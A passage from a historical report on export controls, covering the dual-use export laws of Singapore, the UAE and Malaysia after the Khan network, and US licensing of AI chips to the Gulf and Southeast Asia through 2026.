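But the new group has less control over its members than CoCom did. They agree on what to control and exchange information, but each decides which sales to license. No member can veto another's sale, which CoCom members could do. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994) had predicted that agreement on conventional military technology would be hard to reach. It suggested keeping CoCom's successor separate from the groups that dealt with weapons of mass destruction, where governments already agreed on more.

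There were three such groups: the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the Australia Group for chemical and biological weapons, and the Missile Technology Control Regime. The Office of Technology Assessment had pointed out that very few technologies useful for such weapons came only from the United States, so the United States needed help from other suppliers and from countries that transshipped goods. Wassenaar included many of the suppliers, but Singapore, Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), which were among the most important transit hubs, belonged neither to it nor to any of the other three groups.

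### The Khan network and Resolution 1540

In early 2004 the public learned that the network of A. Q. Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium enrichment program, had used those hubs to sell nuclear technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The Stimson Center's *Export Controls in the United Arab Emirates* (2009) identifies a Dubai company, SMB Computers, as the network's main front. Dubai's attraction was partly commercial. Its Jebel Ali port had opened in 1979, and from 1985 foreigners could own companies outright in the adjoining free zone and import goods for re-export without paying duty.

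The network also manufactured parts in Malaysia, where Khan's closest aide, B. S. A. Tahir, operated. A Malaysian company called SCOPE made components for an advanced centrifuge, a machine that enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Another Malaysian company supplied aluminum rotors for 200 simpler centrifuges that Khan tried to sell to Libya, according to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear security. Authorities intercepted a large shipment of centrifuge parts bound for Libya in containers that bore a Malaysian company's label.

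Neither the UAE nor Malaysia then had a comprehensive law on dual-use exports. Few states had such laws before 2004, according to a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute by Aaron Dunne, a former head of counterproliferation policy at the British customs service (Dunne 2012, *Strategic Trade Controls in the United Arab Emirates*).

On April 28, 2004, the UN Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required every state to maintain "appropriate effective" controls on the export and transshipment of goods related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery. A government outside the four groups could now describe export controls as a duty to the United Nations rather than a favor to Washington. The resolution did not require controls on electronics or computers whose only military use was conventional. Enforcement was also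 weak. A UN committee reviewed national reports, but the Stimson Center found no public sign that the UAE had answered the committee's request for more information.

### Singapore's law of 2002

Singapore, which in 1986 had controlled only munitions and explosives, already had a broader law. The Singapore government's *Strategic Goods (Control) Act 2002* (2002) took effect on January 1, 2003, so neither Resolution 1540 nor the exposure of the Khan network can have prompted it. Singapore was then negotiating a free trade agreement with the United States, which may have given it more reason to avoid a reputation for loose controls. The American role is harder to trace in Singapore than in the UAE.

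The act covers exports, re-exports, electronic transfers of technology, and brokering, which means arranging a sale between two other countries. It also covers unlisted goods that could help make weapons of mass destruction. But according to BIS, traders need a permit for transshipment or transit only if the goods appear on particular schedules, and exceptions may apply depending on how long the goods stay and whether they remain in a free-trade zone. The port therefore did not have to license most of its traffic.

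For its first five years, Singapore's export law apparently omitted many of the goods that Wassenaar members controlled. In late 2007 a US Commerce Department official said that Singapore was about to add more than 1,000 items to its control list, including goods from the Wassenaar and missile lists.

From 2007, Singapore also let firms with good internal compliance programs get one permit for many shipments, much like the old American distribution license. Singapore Customs audits past shipments and inspects suspicious cargo, including cargo in free-trade zones. In a 2008 US cable published by Scoop, an American official recommended Singapore and Hong Kong to the UAE as places that controlled exports without disrupting legitimate business.

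Singapore's courts have punished some violations. In 2023 a Singapore company, Hydronav Services, was fined S$1.1 million (about $810,000) for selling a seabed-mapping sonar to Myanmar's navy after telling the supplier that the user was an Indonesian company. Koo (2024), a trade compliance manager at an aerospace company, cites the case in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* as a sign of rigorous enforcement. Koo's only other example is a businessman who falsified invoices to hide dealings with North Korea. These two cases don't show what share of violations Singapore catches.

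### The UAE and the threat of Country Group C

The United States pressed the UAE much more openly. Iran was one of Dubai's largest markets, and in 2010 it still took 17 percent of the UAE's re-exports. In December 2004 the UAE told the UN committee that it expected to complete a draft export law "in the very near future". The draft was still under review in July 2005, according to a U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi cable (2005).

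A dispute that came to a head in January 2006 shows the effect of the missing law. American officials asked the UAE to search a container in transit to Iran that they believed held American aluminum sheeting. The Emiratis refused, saying they had no legal grounds to search cargo that was not bound for the UAE. They suggested that the US Navy intercept it in the Gulf and that Washington seek a Security Council ban on such goods. US officials saw the response as typical of their difficulties with the UAE. Dunne sees the request as an American attempt to get another country to enforce unilateral US controls, because the aluminum was not on any multilateral list. He adds that Gulf customs law might have allowed a search, but that the UAE could not have seized the aluminum without evidence that it was intended for weapons use.

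Washington was also concerned about American soldiers. Investigators had found US components, apparently smuggled through the UAE, in unexploded roadside bombs in Iraq. On February 26, 2007, BIS published a notice, *Country Group C* (2007), proposing a new category for "Destinations of Diversion Concern". Country groups are lists in the US export rules that determine how the rules treat each destination. The criteria for this one included:

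- a large volume of transit and transshipment
- inadequate export and re-export controls
- a demonstrated inability to control diversion
- a government that was unwilling or unable to help intercept shipments, but not directly involved in diversion itself

Exporters to a listed country might need more licenses and face stricter reviews and longer delays while officials checked buyers. The notice named no country, but Dunne writes that the United States made clear it was aimed at the UAE.

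The threat worked within three weeks. The UAE cabinet approved a draft law in March. On March 12 the economy minister, Sheikha Lubna al-Qassimi, said that her government had written it with the US Commerce Department and that she was "very confident" of staying off the list (Inside Trade 2007, *UAE Develops Export Control Law In Joint Effort With U.S*). The *Financial Times* reported that a few days later the Commerce official in charge of the proposal told colleagues the UAE would not be on the list (quoted in Burns 2007, *UAE Moved From Naughty to Nice List*). BIS never created the list.

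Unlike the earlier threat against Taiwan, this one did not require the United States to restrict any trade. The Stimson Center argues that the label alone would have embarrassed a government trying to build a reputation as a reliable trading hub. But the United States dropped the threat in return for a draft law, without waiting for it to be enacted.

The president of the UAE issued Federal Law No. 13 on August 31, 2007, and an Iranian Foreign Ministry spokesman promptly blamed "illegal" US policy (ExportLawBlog, *UAE Responds to U.S. Pressure and Adopts Export Laws*). The law covered exports, re-exports, transshipment and brokering, and extended to unlisted goods that a trader knew might have a military use (WAM, the Emirati state news agency, *UAE President issues law on commodities subject to import and export control*, 2007). One of the drafters told American visitors that the part on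 strategic goods was modeled on Singapore's law because the two countries were similar trading hubs. The law applied in the free zones, where most re-exports took place. It did not cover goods that passed through without being unloaded, unless officials already had grounds for suspicion.

### From a law to a licensing office

The UAE then had to build a system to administer the law. In September 2007 American officials held a two-day workshop for its legal team. According to the embassy's account, *Successful US* (2007), many of the Emiratis' questions were basic, and they seemed shocked at how many licenses the United States issued each year. They worried that a country that traded goods but did not make them would lack the expertise to judge applications. They asked Washington for advance notice of licensed American exports to or through the UAE, which would have helped them know what to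 look for.

The UAE was slow to implement its export control law. In May 2008 the U.S. State Department's *Counterproliferation Task Force Follow Up* (2008) still recommended that the UAE create a licensing agency, write regulations and adopt a control list covering all four multilateral groups. The UAE amended the law that September. In the summer of 2009, UAE officials told the Americans that they had not yet drafted the regulations or set up licensing, according to another cable from the U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi (2009).

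The first known prosecution had also gone badly. In March 2008 the authorities had accused a man in Dubai of trying to sell 240 kilograms of zirconium, a metal used in nuclear reactors. The court dismissed the case. An Emirati official said that expert witnesses might have misled the court, and that the judge had asked how the zirconium pipe in the case differed from zirconium rods, which were controlled. Prosecutors were appealing.

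Dunne finds that by then a different incentive was driving the work. The UAE had announced plans for nuclear power in April 2008 and needed foreign suppliers, who had to be confident that sensitive equipment would not end up in Iran. The United States and the UAE signed a civilian nuclear agreement in January 2009, but some members of Congress wanted to delay it until the UAE had dealt with Iranian smuggling. In April 2009 the UAE cabinet set up the committee that was to issue export licenses, and by October the country also had a separate nuclear law and regulator. The 2007 threat had quickly led to a statute, but the prospect of nuclear cooperation seems to have done more to build institutions, because the UAE had to keep its suppliers' confidence for years.

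Even so, in March 2012, four and a half years after the law took effect, Dunne reported that the regulations were still in draft and that the UAE had not formally published a control list. In 2007, American officials had understood that the UAE published Singapore's old list with the law, but Dunne found no list attached. Either way, a trader would have struggled to learn which goods needed a license.

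Dunne is sympathetic to the UAE despite these delays. The country was trying to build in a few years what Europe and the United States had built over decades, while handling far more transit cargo and trade with Iran. It was planning to require import licenses for dual-use goods, which neither the United States nor the European Union did, and to set up a customs system that would check each declaration against licenses and company records. It had also asked European governments to notify it of exports bound for the UAE, but in late 2011 none was doing so systematically.

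### Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act

Malaysia began work on its export control law in 2005, after UN Resolution 1540, and passed it on April 5, 2010. The prime minister was due in Washington a week later for President Obama's Nuclear Security Summit, and *Malaysia Finally Adopts National Export Controls* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) suggests he probably did not want to arrive without the law passed. The summit therefore served as a diplomatic deadline, and there seems to have been no public threat like the one to the UAE. In *Strategic Trade Act 2010*, Malaysia's trade ministry (MITI) presents the act as a UN obligation.

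The act took effect on January 1, 2011. It covers exports, transshipment, transit and brokering. Its control list follows the European Union's, so from the start it included the Wassenaar goods that Singapore added only later. Its penalties were harsher than Singapore's or the UAE's. The law set a minimum prison sentence of five years and allowed the death penalty if a violation led to deaths. A first offender in Singapore faced at most two years. Morgan Lewis' *Overview of the UAE's Export Control Regime* (2020) lists the UAE's penalty as at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 500,000 dirhams (about $140,000), or both.

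Severe penalties have little effect if officials seldom detect violations. In *Regulatory Updates* (2025), a presentation to companies in November, MITI said its continuing challenges included coordinating between agencies, using customs data for enforcement, and losing expertise when officials change jobs. It was also reviewing the act to close gaps in its coverage. A few months earlier, Malaysia had introduced a separate permit requirement for exports of American AI chips.

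### Did the laws change behavior?

The best sign that pressure on Dubai affected smugglers comes from Malaysia. NTI reports that Malaysian ports became noticeably more popular with traffickers after Dubai tightened its transshipment controls under American and other pressure. Dubai had been the first choice of traffickers based in Iran and Pakistan. If the report is right, Dubai had become riskier to use, but some of the trade had moved to a country that still had no export control law. It is unclear how much moved, or whether the traffickers were reacting to the 2007 law or to inspections and seizures that did not depend on it.

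The UAE was already stopping shipments before it passed an export law in 2007. The government could cancel a company's operating license or a trader's visa. In 2006 a US official credited it with halting internationally banned goods bound for Iran, even when this required "extra-judicial measures". Seizures after 2007 are therefore weak evidence that the law made a difference.

The widely repeated figure of 40 closed companies has a similar problem. The Stimson Center reported in 2009 that the UAE had used the law, soon after passing it, to shut down 40 companies that sold dual-use goods. In June 2010 the Emirati press reported that the government had closed more than 40 companies. Dunne found that the 2010 reports referred to 41 bank accounts, not companies, and that the authorities had closed them under laws on money laundering and terrorist financing. This does not disprove the 2009 claim,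 but it is a reason to be cautious about it.

People close to the trade doubted that the law was working. The deputy president of the Iranian Business Council in Dubai told reporters that it had "virtually had no effect". In December 2008 an Emirati official complained to American diplomats that for every shipment they discussed, another 100 were probably getting through (U.S. Embassy Abu Dhabi 2008). Neither man gave a measurement. In 2009 another official said that one port screened 1,000 items of cargo a day and picked out five to ten for closer inspection, but he did not say how many of those were illegal.

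Licensing figures would be better evidence, because a working system should produce applications and refusals. Hong Kong could count both its licenses and its prosecutions in the 1980s. The UAE could not have produced comparable figures for the first years after its law, because it was not yet running a licensing system. For Singapore and Malaysia, the public record covers the rules and procedures better than it covers how often officials refused a license or stopped a shipment.

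Dunne concluded that the UAE had enforced UN sanctions on Iran despite the gaps in its system. The UAE was much less willing to enforce restrictions that only the United States had imposed. It detained and sent back goods that came directly from the United States in breach of American rules, but normally let such goods continue if they arrived through a third country, as several large EU countries also did.

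## 2022–January 2025: AI chip licensing reaches the Gulf and Southeast Asia

In October 2022 the United States introduced an export control that no multilateral group had agreed to, the kind the UAE had been reluctant to enforce. It covered the advanced chips that companies use to train and run AI models. BIS wanted to keep these chips from China because it feared they would help the military design weapons and the state carry out surveillance. The license requirement applied at first only to China and, soon afterward, Macau. By January 2025 BIS had extended it, on paper, to every country, largely because chips sold elsewhere could end up in China or serve Chinese companies from abroad.

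### How powerful is a chip?

BIS defined the controlled chips by performance. The 2022 rule multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of each operation, meaning the size of the numbers it works with. Companies complained that there were several ways to calculate the speed. In October 2023, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the agency replaced this measure with a more precise one, total processing performance (TPP):

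TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second the chip can, at its theoretical peak, multiply two numbers and add a third. The formula doubles it because the multiplication and the addition count as separate operations.

Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large AI models, has a peak speed of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. That figure already counts each multiplication and addition separately, so it doesn't need to be doubled, and the TPP is 989 × 16, or 15,824. With 8-bit numbers the chip runs twice as fast, but each operation counts for half as much, so the TPP is almost the same. A manufacturer therefore gains nothing by advertising its chip at a different bit length.

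The 2023 rule put any data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more in the most tightly controlled category. The H100's TPP is more than three times that threshold. A chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 also qualified if its performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimeters, was at least 5.92. BIS explained that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI.

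### Chips that never touch the United States

Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them. A chip going from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States, so an ordinary export rule would not apply to it.

The foreign direct product rule covers such shipments. A foreign-made chip comes under US law if its maker produced it directly from certain American technology or software, or if the factory or a major part of its equipment is a product of such technology. The chip must also be of a controlled type and bound for a destination or customer that the rule covers. In 2022 the destinations were China and Macau. BIS extended the rule to more countries in 2023 and to the whole world in January 2025.

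The rule resembles the US claim in the 1980s to control products that foreign firms made from US technical data, but it reaches much further because advanced chip factories everywhere use American tools and design software. The United States now claimed the right to stop a Taiwanese factory from filling an order for a customer in the Gulf, whereas in the 1950s only the Swiss government could stop the sale of a Swiss machine tool.

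Chipmakers may not know exactly what they are making for a customer, so BIS gave them a warning sign to look for. A product that would have more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the very fast memory that AI chips use, probably needed a license for the listed destinations. The chipmaker then had to find out more or apply for a license.

Many companies that commented on the 2022 rule warned that the burden on re-exporters could lead firms to design American content out of their products, as European firms had warned in the 1980s. BIS responded by requiring US exporters to put the chip's control classification on the invoice, so that foreign buyers would at least know how it was classified. Designing out American content had become harder since the 1980s. A Swedish firm in 1986 could look for a Japanese component, but a company trying to escape the foreign direct product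 rule would also have to replace American design software and factory equipment.

### October 2023: the Gulf needs licenses

BIS used its existing country groups to extend the controls beyond China. Group D:1 lists countries that raise national security concerns, D:4 those that raise missile proliferation concerns, and D:5 those under a US arms embargo, including China. The 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17, required a license to send the most powerful data center chips to any country in D:1, D:4 or D:5 that was not also in A:5 or A:6, the groups for trusted partners.

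The UAE, Saudi Arabia and Qatar were in D:4, so their companies now needed American permission to buy such chips. In Southeast Asia the rule applied to Vietnam, which was in D:1. Israel was also in D:4 but was exempt because it was in A:6 too.

On paper the terms for the Gulf were mild, because BIS would presume approval for buyers there. It would presume denial for buyers in D:5 countries and Macau, and for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in one of those places, wherever the chips were going. A Chinese cloud company building a data center in Sweden would therefore need a license and could expect BIS to refuse it.

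BIS said it added these countries in the 2023 rule because of the risk of diversion to China. But the rule used existing country groups, drawn up for other purposes, that matched this risk only roughly. Malaysia was in none of the three D groups and Singapore was in A:6, so exports to them did not need a license, although both had been transit hubs for decades. The Country Group C that BIS proposed in 2007 would have singled out countries with heavy transshipment and weak controls.

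The rule also did little to prevent remote access, meaning the use of chips in a data center abroad over a network. It restricted shipments to Chinese-owned data centers, but a Chinese company could still rent chips in someone else's data center. BIS asked cloud companies what further rules would work.

### G42 chooses American technology

G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, was the most prominent Gulf buyer to change its behavior in these months. According to Fortune's *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in Emirati AI company G42* (2024), the UAE's national security adviser oversaw the company. Besides AI models, its business included cloud services for banks and, through a subsidiary, health care and the country's genome program.

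American officials worried that G42 was too close to the Chinese government and that China could get advanced US technology through it. In late 2023 the company announced that it was cutting ties with Chinese technology firms, selling its investments in China and moving to non-Chinese technology (Middle East AI News, *Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment a pivotal moment for G42*). Its commitment to cut ties covered its Chinese hardware suppliers (ABC17 News, *Microsoft invests $1.5 billion in AI firm G42*).

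G42's reward became public in April 2024, when Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in the company for a minority stake (Microsoft, 2024). Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board, and G42 would move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The two companies would build data centers for customers in the Middle East, Central Asia and Africa, and would support a $1 billion fund to train developers.

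Microsoft and G42 also signed a binding "Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement". Despite the name, the parties were the two companies, which had drafted it in close consultation with the US and UAE governments. It committed them to comply with American and international rules on trade, security and the responsible use of AI. Microsoft described the agreement in general terms and gave no number of chips.

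This was closer to Finland's 1987 arrangement, in which a business association screened exports, than to a treaty. In the UAE, an American company, Microsoft, took on much of the oversight. It would have a seat on G42's board and run the platform where G42 kept its data, so it would be better placed than a visiting inspector to notice a problem.

But Microsoft was also an investor in G42 and was selling it cloud services. It had reason to protect its standing in Washington and to keep a large customer supplied with chips. The public evidence that G42 had broken with China came mainly from G42 and Microsoft.

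It is also hard to say how much the license requirement influenced G42's decision to break with Chinese suppliers. The timing suggests a link, since G42 announced the break in the same season that BIS extended licensing to the UAE. But American concern about the company did not depend on the new rule, and G42 had commercial reasons to want American partners. It had already built Jais, an Arabic language model, with the US chipmaker Cerebras. The requirement probably gave Washington more leverage without being the only reason for the decision.

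### Approving data centers in advance

A single large data center may need tens of thousands of chips, delivered in many shipments. On October 2, 2024, BIS published a rule that allowed the agency to approve a data center in advance. The rule expanded an older program for "validated end users", companies that BIS had vetted so that exporters could ship to them without a license for each shipment.

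The idea resembled the distribution license of the 1980s, but dealers approved under that license resold computers, and officials could easily lose track of the machines. A data center keeps its chips, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could approve a specific building and later check whether the chips were still there. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), BIS recalled that it had justified the 2024 rule partly by the good that AI might do in fields such as health care and education.

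### The AI Diffusion Rule

That framework, known as the AI Diffusion Rule, came out on January 13, 2025, a week before President Biden left office. It extended the license requirement for the most powerful chips to the whole world, with terms that varied by country. A headline that day on Fortune's *Biden administration announces more AI chip export restrictions* (2025) described the aim as keeping China from gaining access "through third countries". CoCom had used the term "third countries" for non-members.

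The top group was the United States and 18 partners. Companies based there could receive chips without any cap under a license exception, after certifying that they would follow certain conditions. The bottom group was China, the other arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and BIS would presume denial of license applications for them. Lawyers called the top group "Tier 1" and the middle group "Tier 2", as in Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Tier 2 had about 120 countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

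Each middle-tier country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 through 2027, according to the regulatory text in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) from AGORA, an online archive of AI laws. BIS would presume approval until the country reached its cap and then refuse further licenses. Dividing the cap by the H100's 15,824 TPP gives about 49,900 chips, which the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rounded to 50,000. The rule's other allowances convert to H100s in the same way.

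| Allowance | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year (no license needed) | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Middle-tier country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Middle-tier country whose government gave assurances | up to 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| Approved "national" company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| The same company in 2027 | 5.064 billion | 320,000 |

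Because BIS set the caps in TPP, they would have allowed fewer chips as each chip became more powerful. Nvidia's newer B200 has a TPP of about 36,000, so a cap of 790 million TPP would have allowed only about 22,000 B200s.

A government could double its country's cap by signing an agreement with the United States. The White House said such agreements would align the two countries' policies on export controls, clean energy and technology security. They were the closest equivalent to Section 5(k), but with a smaller reward: under Section 5(k), cooperating countries were supposed to get the same treatment as CoCom members, at least in principle, whereas a middle-tier country that signed would still have had a cap. When the rule came out, the list of countries that had given assurances was empty.

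### Who could run the data centers

The rule gave its largest allowances to companies, through a general system similar to the G42 arrangement. It created two kinds of approved data center operator. A "universal" operator had to be headquartered in one of the trusted countries. After one approval, it could build in many places, but it could put no more than 25 percent of its AI computing power outside the trusted countries and no more than 7 percent in any single country outside them. American operators also had to keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

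A "national" operator could have its headquarters in the middle tier but needed a separate approval for each country where it wanted to build. Chips for approved operators did not count against the country caps. In the UAE, for example, Microsoft could have applied to build as a universal operator and G42 as a national one, while smaller buyers shared the country's 50,000 chips.

National operators depended on their governments as well as on BIS. One part of the rule required an agreement between the US government and the operator's government before approval, though another provided only that BIS might seek assurances first. If either government later withdrew from an agreement, the operator could lose its status.

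Operators also had to accept conditions that went far beyond a promise not to re-export:

- They had to stop relying on advanced chips and certain networking equipment from Chinese companies, and disclose Chinese investors with more than a very small stake.
- They had to meet the US government's security standards for highly sensitive cloud systems, with a yearly check by an outside assessor.
- Twice a year they had to report how many chips they had and where, and they had to let BIS inspect their records and sites.
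- They could not train the most advanced AI models outside the trusted countries, or rent out computing power for companies based elsewhere to do so, without permission.

National operators also had to give BIS lists of their customers and show that the chips had not left the country. One suggested method was to measure how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers. A long delay would suggest that the chips had moved.

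The new conditions had the same purpose as the FMV's yearly inspections of American computers in Sweden, but they required the operator to report directly to the US government. They also covered customers' use of the chips over a network. Customers could still use finished AI models remotely, and operators could adapt an advanced model using up to a quarter of the computing operations it originally took to train it.

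### Where the former neutrals ended up

Sweden, Finland and Ireland were among the 18 trusted partners, but Austria and Switzerland were not. All five had been neutral in the Cold War and were founding members of the Wassenaar Arrangement.

| Destination | Most powerful chips under the 2023 rule | Under the Diffusion Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Finland, Ireland | No license | Trusted, no cap |
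| Austria, Switzerland | No license | Middle tier, capped |
| Singapore, Malaysia | No license | Middle tier, capped |
| United Arab Emirates | License, with approval presumed | Middle tier, capped |

The 2023 column assumes that the buyer was not a company from China or another arms-embargoed country.

Switzerland now ranked below Sweden, reversing their order in the 1980s, when Switzerland was the first neutral to get CoCom-style licensing and Sweden complained of being behind. The former CoCom members Portugal, Greece, Turkey and Luxembourg were in the middle tier, while South Korea and Taiwan, which CoCom had tried to recruit as third countries, were in the top tier.

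The White House said that the trusted partners had strong systems for protecting technology and technology industries aligned with American interests. Those criteria do not easily explain why Ireland was included and Switzerland, with its long record of export licensing, was left out. Alliance membership does not fully explain the list either. Sweden and Finland had recently joined NATO, but Ireland was not a member, and several NATO members were in the middle tier. Making chips or chipmaking equipment may have helped Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands qualify.

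Malaysia and Singapore had passed export laws covering transshipment and brokering, but the rule gave them the same basic cap as countries with no such laws. Their governments could have asked for a higher cap in return for an agreement with the United States.

### Was the rule worth its cost?

Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, argued that the rule would make it hard for America's competitors to use smuggling and remote access to evade controls, and would encourage friendly countries to use trusted suppliers (Dawn (2025)). A cap limits smuggling because a country cannot pass on more chips than it receives. The cap would also have covered Malaysia and Singapore, which the 2023 rule had missed. The administration also wanted to keep the training of the most advanced models in the United States and allied countries because it expected such models to make cyberattacks and weapons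 of mass destruction easier to develop.

The White House also presented the rule as a relief for most buyers. The great majority of orders, many of them from universities and hospitals, were for fewer than 1,700 chips and would no longer need a license. This benefited buyers in the Gulf, where the 2023 rule had required a license, but not Swiss or Malaysian buyers, who had not needed one before.

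Nvidia, which stood to lose sales, said the rules "would do nothing to enhance US security" and were a measure against China in name only. It also complained of a regulatory "morass" of more than 200 pages (MeriTalk). Other critics thought the rules would hand important markets to US rivals.

That last objection is the most serious, because the rule depended on middle-tier countries having no other supplier. In the 1980s the American threat to restrict sales to Taiwan was weak partly because Taiwan could buy from Japan. In 2025 the main alternative to American AI chips was Chinese ones, and a cap would push buyers toward China if those chips were good enough and available in large numbers. Otherwise, most governments would have to accept the American terms. In the short run the United States was probably in a stronger position than it had been with Taiwan, since Nvidia's chips were better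 and China needed its own production at home. But a country planning data centers for the next ten years also had to consider what chips China might be selling during that time.

Governments in the middle tier objected to their rank as well as to the limit on chips. The European Commission said it was concerned that the rule limited access for some EU members and not others. The EU is a single market, but only 10 of its 27 members were in the trusted tier, so a company moving chips from Germany to Austria could have needed an American license and used up part of Austria's cap. Governments that considered themselves American allies could also see from a published list that Washington trusted them less than their neighbors, whereas the neutrals of 1951 had been able to keep their arrangements secret.

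The rule gave companies until May 15, 2025, to comply with most of its requirements, which left the Trump administration to decide whether to enforce it. Days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule and would write a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. BIS argued that the rule would have burdened American companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Industry and US partners and allies had protested before the decision, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

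The caps therefore never took effect, so nobody found out whether they would have reduced smuggling or driven buyers to China. The administration negotiated with countries one at a time, beginning in the Gulf that same May. BIS did not formally rescind most of the rule until November 2026.

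## 2025–July 2026: the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia gain access to AI chips

President Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the UAE in May 2025, the same week his administration dropped the Diffusion Rule's caps. The chip sales he announced there were far larger than the caps, but most were still only plans a year later.

### The May 2025 agreements

Under a preliminary agreement, the UAE would import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, beginning in 2025, according to AGSI, a Washington institute that studies the Gulf states. G42, the Abu Dhabi company that had announced a break with its Chinese suppliers in 2023, would get 20 percent, or 100,000 chips a year, according to Middle East AI News' *US to ease AI chip export rules for UAE*. The rest would presumably go to American companies with data centers in the country.

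If all the chips were about as powerful as Nvidia's B200, one year's imports would total 18 billion TPP. That is about 23 times what the Diffusion Rule's basic cap would have allowed the country over three years, though the comparison exaggerates the change because chips for approved operators would not have counted against the cap. G42's share would total about 10.8 billion TPP over three years, roughly twice the 5 billion that an approved Emirati company could have reached by 2027 under the old rule.

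Many of the chips would go to a new 10-square-mile campus in Abu Dhabi. G42 is leading its design and construction, with OpenAI, Nvidia, Oracle and Cisco as partners. Its planned capacity is 5 gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. The first part, a 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, was to start with 200 megawatts.

Saudi Arabia had no company like G42, so it launched one, Humain, just before Trump arrived. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund owns Humain, which quickly signed agreements with American suppliers. Nvidia planned data centers with 500 megawatts of capacity, and Amazon's cloud business was to invest more than $5 billion, according to the Middle East Institute. According to Techreport, Humain also signed a $10 billion agreement with the chipmaker AMD for another 500 megawatts and ordered 18,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. Humain still needed export approval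 from the Commerce Department for its data centers.

Both governments also promised investment. The UAE had pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and its AI agreement committed it to match its domestic data center spending with investment in American data centers. Particle News' *Trump Finalizes AI Chip Deals with UAE and Saudi Arabia* puts the Saudi commitments at $600 billion.

The security promises were vaguer. The White House said that the UAE had promised "stringent measures" against diversion and would control who could use the technology (The Cipher Brief). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, argued that a security agreement and a "trust but verify" approach would easily deal with diversion. He said that AI hardware was so large that it was "not like diamonds smuggled in a briefcase" (The National (2025)). An inspector can count server racks, but the count does not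 show whether a Chinese company is using the chips over a network. Chuck Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, was skeptical of the agreements.

The administration did not publish the main terms. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* suggested that some might still be unsettled.

### Announced, licensed and delivered

Licenses were slow to follow. In the summer of 2025, officials in Washington were still worried that China could get American technology through the UAE, and were weighing whether to allow direct chip sales to G42, whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the UAE's national security adviser and a brother of its president (Middle East Eye, citing *The Wall Street Journal*).

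The United States avoided the problem by issuing the first licenses only to American companies operating in the UAE, after the two governments had agreed on the Emirati investments. In October, Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025) reported that G42 had been left out and was arguing that its "gold-standard" security measures made it safe for G42 to own the chips itself.

On November 19, 2025, the Commerce Department approved sales of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each to G42 and Humain (Soliman 2026, *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*). For G42, this was about a third of the yearly share discussed in May. But even at the B200's rating, 35,000 chips come to about 1.26 billion TPP, 1.6 times the basic cap that the Diffusion Rule had set for a whole country.

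Commerce made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements," which it did not publish. In a memo for the Middle East Institute, Soliman urged the department to publish them, partly so that other countries that wanted chips would know what to offer.

G42 has said in general terms that a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment, which it said was approved under BIS guidelines, would govern the chips (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). The company also discussed a "common operating picture", which would let American officials check that nobody was using its clusters in breach of US export rules. This could help with remote access. In the 1980s Sweden's FMV inspected American computers on Washington's behalf, whereas this system would let American officials do some of the checking themselves.

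It is unclear how much of the common operating picture exists. In February 2026 Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing that G42 had agreed to build it, and called it "unprecedented" (TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*). He said it might later extend to other members of Pax Silica, a US-led coalition on technology supply chains. But after a US–UAE meeting on March 26, the State Department said only that G42 and its American partners were "exploring" the idea. The department described the Regulated Technology Environment as already operational (Bloomberg Government's *US, UAE to 'Deepen' AI Export Controls Talks After Joint Meeting* (2026)).

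The UAE's ambassador in Washington, Yousef Al Otaiba, said that the first chips under the agreement arrived in May 2026, a year after Trump's visit.

| Buyer | Announced or discussed | Licensed by the end of 2025 | Reported delivered by July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G42 | 100,000 chips a year | Up to 35,000 | A "first batch", number not given |
| American companies in the UAE | Presumably up to 400,000 a year | Some, number not given | No figure |
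| Humain | 18,000 in its first Nvidia order, more later | Up to 35,000 | No figure |

### A new status for the UAE

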